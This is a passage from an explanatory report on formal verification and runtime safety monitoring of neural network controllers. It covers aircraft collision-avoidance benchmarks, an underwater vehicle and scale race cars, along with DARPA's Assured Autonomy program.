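The tools also model the aircraft's motion differently, which makes NNV's result the stronger proof, though it took longer to compute. NNV uses CORA, which encloses the nonlinear motion, including the motion between advisories. For nnenum, the researchers simulated the motion numerically and approximated it with a linear model around each small set. They describe no step that bounds the error of this approximation, and nnenum checks the distance only every two seconds. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger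 zone in 0.83 seconds, between two checks. The large separations make a missed collision unlikely here.

In the head-on encounter and the intruder tail chase, the tools disagreed about which advisories the networks would give, even though both ran the same networks on what should have been the same motion. Over 1,000 random simulations of the tail chase, the aircraft's position differed between the tools by 243 feet on average and by about 1,100 feet at most. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences between the solvers may have caused this. Near the boundary between two advisories, a tiny difference can change the advisory and then the rest of the flight. Both versions were safe, but a proof about one implementation may not describe exactly what another will do.

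Neither paper states how many control periods its proofs cover. A proof for a head-on encounter would have to cover at least 50 to reach the moment when the aircraft would have met.

Proving ten encounters safe does not show that the whole system is safe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran, who worked on both studies, rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier states that lead to them. They found the compressed system unsafe even though they assumed perfect sensors. The results are compatible, since ten boxes of starting states can be safe while other states are not. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) later proposed closed-loop benchmarks close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where verification can reveal more.

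### VerticalCAS

The AINNCS competition includes a simpler system, VerticalCAS, which gives a pilot a new advisory every second on whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The nine advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend" and six instructions to climb or descend at a minimum rate.

Sasaki and colleagues give those minimum rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, but the unit must be feet per minute, because a climb of 1,500 feet per second would be faster than sound. An ordinary climb rate is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The benchmark's starting climb rates, however, are in feet per second, because the equations add them directly to a height in feet once a second.

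At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The height difference must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten steps. If h is the intruder's height relative to the aircraft, w the aircraft's climb rate and a its acceleration, each one-second step is

h⁺ = h − w − 0.5a, w⁺ = w + a

Most advisories let the pilot choose from three accelerations. After an instruction to climb, for example, the pilot can choose g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The requirement must hold for every choice. Because some tools cannot check every choice efficiently, the organisers also allow two fixed strategies, in which the pilot always takes either the middle acceleration or the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder at that step.

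| Starting descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | "Worst" acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach, which tried only the middle strategy, agrees on its four.

In the case at 22.5 feet per second, the pilot's choice of acceleration can determine whether the aircraft meets the requirement. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network calls for a climb from the first second, the middle acceleration shrinks the gap to 102.8 feet after two seconds, and then the gap grows. With the weakest permitted climb, the gap is 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 feet after three, which violates the requirement.

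At 28.5 feet per second, no controller could meet the requirement, because even the strongest permitted climb, g/3 from the first second, leaves a gap of at most 97.5 feet after two seconds. The same is true at 25.5 feet per second if the aircraft starts less than about 129.5 feet above the intruder.

The pilot is allowed to make the choices in either strategy, so a violation under either one disproves the full requirement at that descent rate. The requirement therefore fails at three of the four descent rates and remains unproved at the fourth, 19.5 feet per second. With up to three choices at each of ten steps, there can be as many as 59,049 sequences of choices, and the two strategies cover only two of them from any one starting state. The "worst" strategy is not guaranteed to be the worst over all ten steps, because it picks the most dangerous acceleration one second at a time, and a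 different choice could lead the networks to give a worse advisory later.

The ten steps start 25 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation and end when 15 seconds remain. The aircraft are still far apart horizontally during these steps, so the violations are not near mid-air collisions. A "verified" verdict also does not cover the later seconds, when a collision could happen.

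### An airplane controller that fails

In the competition's airplane benchmark, verification tools exposed a bad controller. The aircraft model has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A neural network trained to imitate example control commands sets three forces and three turning moments every 0.1 seconds. The aircraft starts at the origin without rotating, and each velocity component and orientation angle can start anywhere from 0 to 1. For two seconds, its sideways position and all three angles must stay between −1 and 1.

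CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found runs that break this requirement, taking 6.8, 6.1 and 1.9 seconds respectively. The JuliaReach team started the aircraft with all six uncertain values at their maximum, and it drifted past the sideways limit within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. According to the benchmark's equations, an aircraft with no control forces would drift sideways from this start at about 1.27 units per second and cross the limit after about 0.79 seconds, so the controller makes the drift worse. CORA and JuliaReach also computed a reachable set around their failing runs, which rules out numerical error in the simulation as the cause of the violation.

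## The underwater vehicle and DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of this work through its Assured Autonomy program, announced in August 2017. The program's aim was to get evidence that vehicles with machine-learned parts are safe, both before they enter service and while they operate.

### What the program set out to do

When it announced the program, DARPA (2017) argued that existing ways of showing safety do not suit such vehicles. Most safety standards assume that there is a human operator and that the system stops learning once it is in service. Comparing a driverless vehicle's accident rate with that of human drivers could take millions of physical trials over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives very little confidence about rare, severe accidents. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, favoured stating safety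 goals explicitly and collecting evidence that a system meets them.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the aim "continual assurance", meaning that engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that judgement as the system and its surroundings change. Under this definition, a closed-loop proof provides only the provisional assurance established at design time.

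The plan had three phases and ran until 2022, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017). Research teams worked with organisations that had vehicles to test. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first 18 months. One group of teams worked with Boeing to test a small aircraft that taxied on its own, steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect equipment on the seabed without a map of the area. DARPA reports that machine learning significantly reduced the time and energy the underwater mission needed, but gives no figures. Neema said important work remained before any of these technologies could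 be used in the real world.

### Vanderbilt's project

Vanderbilt's project was Assurance-Based Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC). Gabor Karsai led it, and Johnson was one of several co-investigators. Vanderbilt lists its funding as $7.4 million and its dates as April 2018 to April 2022, while Johnson lists it as running until 2023.

Johnson's team worked on verification, including NNV. According to Vanderbilt University, one of the project's targets was to verify networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, in less than an hour. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues report verifying VGG-16 in 574 seconds on one processor core. That proof covers a very small set of inputs, consisting of one image plus a single noise pattern scaled by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

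Xenofon Koutsoukos's team built "assurance monitors", which detect when a network receives inputs unlike its training data. One version uses a second network that compresses each camera image and reconstructs it, usually poorly if the image is unfamiliar. The monitor calculates what fraction of a set of known images had reconstruction errors at least as large. A run of very small fractions sets off an alarm. In one test, the researchers trained an emergency braking system on simulated scenes with little or no rain, then checked whether the monitor detected a change in the weather. Karsai and colleagues report short delays and few false alarms. The alarm can warn that the network may be wrong, but it does not show whether the vehicle is about to crash.

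The project also produced a software toolchain for collecting training data, training networks and testing them. Engineers can use it to build an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad safety claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Another tool, ReSonAte, estimates how risky conditions are while the system is operating. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* also describes the team's example system, a simulated underwater vehicle based on the commercial BlueROV2.

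### The underwater vehicle

The underwater vehicle must inspect a pipeline without hitting anything. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tried to prove that its neural network controller avoids a stationary obstacle. They used only a simulated vehicle, which is 2 metres long and travels at about 1.5 metres per second.

In the original simulation, the vehicle detects obstacles by sonar. Software uses the readings to calculate the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle would pass if it held its course. The controller network takes these two numbers as input and outputs four values, which a nonlinear function converts into a desired speed and change of heading. A conventional low-level controller then operates the vehicle. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for turning when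 the path was clear and rewarding it for turning when an obstacle was in the way.

This chain was too complicated to verify. The researchers kept the controller network, which has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and replaced everything around it:

- A network with seven hidden layers of 10 neurons replaces the sonar. It calculates the controller's two inputs from the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle.
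- A network with 50 neurons in three hidden layers replaces the nonlinear function.
- A linear model with eight state variables replaces the vehicle and its low-level controller.

To get the linear model, the researchers put the simulated vehicle through a range of manoeuvres, recorded its motion and fitted the matrices in

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t)

where u is the commanded speed and heading change, and y is the vehicle's position and heading. Each step lasts one second. The model has only two spatial dimensions because the vehicle keeps a constant depth. On a test path, its position differed from the original simulation by about 0.6 metres on average.

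To be safe, the vehicle must stay more than 2 metres from the centre of the obstacle, a box with 1-metre edges. At each step, the analysis passes star sets through all three networks without approximation, updates the plant's state, and encloses the resulting states in one box. It continues until the vehicle has passed the obstacle or the computed set touches the forbidden zone.

The researchers tried four scenarios. The distances below follow from the starting positions and headings they list.

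| Scenario | Distance to obstacle at start (m) | Closest approach on a straight course (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor correction | 23.8 | 8.2 | safe, past the obstacle after 24 s |
| Immediate correction | 48.9 | 0.4 | safe, past the obstacle after 30 s |
| Close start | 16.9 | 3.6 | inconclusive after 11 s |
| New path | 30.9 | 3.7 | safe, past the obstacle after 29 s |

The immediate-correction scenario is the most informative because it is the only one in which the vehicle would break the requirement by going straight from its listed start. The controller had to turn the vehicle, and the analysis proved that it turned far enough. In the new-path scenario, the vehicle stayed at least 12 metres from the obstacle, a much wider detour than it needed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that such behaviour may be undesirable and attribute it to how they rewarded the network in training.

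In the close-start scenario, the computed set touched the forbidden zone at the eleventh step. The paper labels the scenario "unsafe" but also calls the result inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is correct, because the computed set is an over-approximation and may include states the vehicle can't reach.

The size of the starting set may have contributed to this. The researchers let each of the eight state variables vary by 0.0001 in either direction. These variables have no direct physical meaning, but comparing the listed states with the listed positions suggests that a change of 0.0001 in the first variable moves the vehicle by roughly four metres. If so, the starting set was several metres long, which makes the three successful proofs more impressive, and some of the starts in the close-start scenario were on course for the forbidden zone.

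### How far the underwater proofs reach

The proofs apply to the simplified model, and the researchers did not add its 0.6-metre average error to the computed sets. The error matters little when the vehicle passes 12 metres away, but it could matter in a close pass. If the vehicle's position refers to its centre, a separation of 2 metres can leave only about 0.3 metres between its nose and a corner of the box. The paper gives no error for the two networks that replace the sonar and the nonlinear function. The proofs also check the distance only once a second, and the vehicle travels about 1.5 metres between checks.

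Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that their results extend to any case with the same distance and closest point of approach, because those are the controller's only inputs. This claim seems too strong. The controller would give the same first command, but the vehicle's response depends on all eight state variables, including those that describe its current motion.

The paper describes its method as scalable but reports no computing times. It leaves three things to future work: continuous-time plant models, networks with smoothly curved activation functions, and the task of following a pipe while avoiding obstacles.

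The proofs also assume that the vehicle knows where the obstacle is. In slides about the work with Northrop Grumman, Johnson describes the separate problem of verifying the networks that label each pixel of a sonar image as an obstacle, a pipe or something else. In 2021, the group published an open-loop method for such networks. It calculates the percentage of pixels whose labels provably stay correct when the image changes slightly.

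### Checking safety while the vehicle runs

A proof made in advance has to cover everything the network might do over the whole time horizon. The Simplex architecture instead lets an unverified network drive the vehicle, checks each command just before or as the vehicle carries it out, and hands control to a trusted backup if the command could lead to danger.

Deciding when to switch is difficult. If the system switches too late, the backup cannot prevent a crash, but if it switches too early, the network is rarely in control. Before 2014, engineers worked out the switching rule in advance. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, combined this advance calculation with a reachable set that the system computes as it runs. They proved that the combination is still safe and that it lets the main controller act in more situations.

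They tested it on an inverted pendulum, which a controller must keep upright. The usable region of states was 227 per cent larger than with the earlier approach, according to the conference paper. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes it as "over twice as large", so the conference figure may mean 2.27 times the size. For the journal version, they also ran the computation on small embedded processors, which they describe as a first for this kind of analysis.

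The algorithm covers the vehicle's possible states over the next second or so with a chain of boxes. It starts with a few large time steps, which give a quick but loose answer. If time remains, it halves the step and starts again, so each pass takes about twice as long as the last and gives a tighter result. Every completed pass over-approximates the possible states, so the system can stop after any pass with a valid answer.

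Stopping early makes the result less precise but not incorrect. Many safety-critical systems, however, need a guaranteed upper limit on computing time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, criticise earlier algorithms because they improve their precision over time but don't guarantee such a limit.

### Race cars with learned controllers

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a one-tenth-scale race car. The plant model has two state variables for position, one for speed and one for heading. A learned controller chooses the steering angle 20 times a second while the car holds a fixed speed.

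For each steering command, the program has 25 milliseconds to compute where the car could go if it held that angle for one second. It represents the possible positions as boxes and checks each one against the walls and obstacles as it goes. If a box overlaps one of them, the program repeats the computation with smaller steps, in case the overlap is only approximation error. If the overlap remains, a backup controller steers the car towards open space. The learned controller regains control after its commands have looked safe for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds.

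The researchers tested four learned controllers. Two imitate a conventional driving program, one using camera images and the other lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The other two learned from lidar data by reinforcement learning, and one of these is a simple linear formula instead of a neural network. None had encountered obstacles in training. The table shows how much of the time each steered in simulation, on a track with six randomly placed traffic cones.

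| Learned controller | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Lidar network, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Lidar network, reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Linear formula, reinforcement learning | 67% | 46% | 27% |

The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs (about 6.5 per cent), which lasted up to a minute each and were done with and without cones. Of the crashes, 53 happened at the highest speed with the two imitation controllers. Musau and colleagues eliminated those 53 crashes by looking more than one second ahead. They had chosen one second because the real car can stop in that time, but the simulated car has different friction and needs longer.

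They describe the result as a 93.5 per cent success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour. That overstates what the experiment measured, because they do not report how often the same controllers crash without the monitor. Karsai and colleagues do make that comparison in an earlier demonstration with a camera network. The car collided when the network drove alone and did not when the monitor was on, but the slides give no crash counts.

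The real car did not crash in 80 runs on a track without obstacles. With the 25-millisecond limit, the safety check averaged about 9 to 11 milliseconds on the car's own computer and missed its deadline at most 0.07 per cent of the time. The learned controllers ran on a separate computer because the camera network needed too much of the car's processing power.

These runs are good evidence that the check is fast enough, but they show less about making learned controllers safe. The backup drove the car between 74 and 91 per cent of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings. The monitor kept intervening because most of the track was less than a metre wide, and at 1 metre per second, holding almost any steering angle for a full second would take the car into a wall.

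### What the runtime check assumes

The main advantage of the runtime check is that it needs only the network's latest steering command, not an analysis of the network. The camera network has about 1.6 million weights, and an advance proof would need a model of what the camera sees from every position on the track. Because the runtime check looks only at the command, it can catch a bad one whatever the cause, including poor training or an unfamiliar image.

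The algorithm still relies on the plant model, and Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if that model represents the real car well. The friction problem in simulation shows how a mismatch can matter, just as changing the plant model reversed the cruise-control verdicts. The algorithm can also take a range of possible dynamics instead of a single model.

The check also depends on sensors for the car's position, speed and heading, and on a map of the walls and cones that the researchers supplied in advance. The monitor would not detect an obstacle missing from that map. The researchers left moving obstacles for later work.

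The backup controller is another weak point. The original Simplex design requires a verified backup, but Musau and colleagues used an unverified one because they wanted to test the switching method. The complete system therefore has no safety proof, even though the reachability calculation comes with a proof, and the car can enter a state from which every possible path ends in a crash. The calculation holds the steering angle fixed, but the learned controller may choose a different angle a twentieth of a second later. The program checks that angle too, but by then the backup may have no safe way out.

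### Johnson's view of what verification is for

In the presentation by Karsai and colleagues, the slides on the work of Johnson's team describe verification before deployment as important and monitoring during operation as "essential". This matches DARPA's idea of continual assurance. It also fits the limits of the team's results, since a proof that covers only 30 seconds of the underwater vehicle's operation cannot cover a long mission.

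In the 2020 article that explained why open-loop proofs are not enough, Tran, Xiang and Johnson also advocate building verification into training, according to an editor's note that Vanderbilt University reproduces. In a 2022 paper, Xiaodong Yang, Johnson and others present a similar method. They compute which of a network's possible outputs break a requirement, measure how far those outputs are from the safe region, and retrain the network to reduce that distance. They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks and a simulated rocket lander, and report producing networks that provably meet several requirements with almost no loss of performance.

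Johnson's work for DARPA continues in the Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems project, which Johnson lists as running from 2023 to 2027. It is part of DARPA's ANSR program and concerns systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic.
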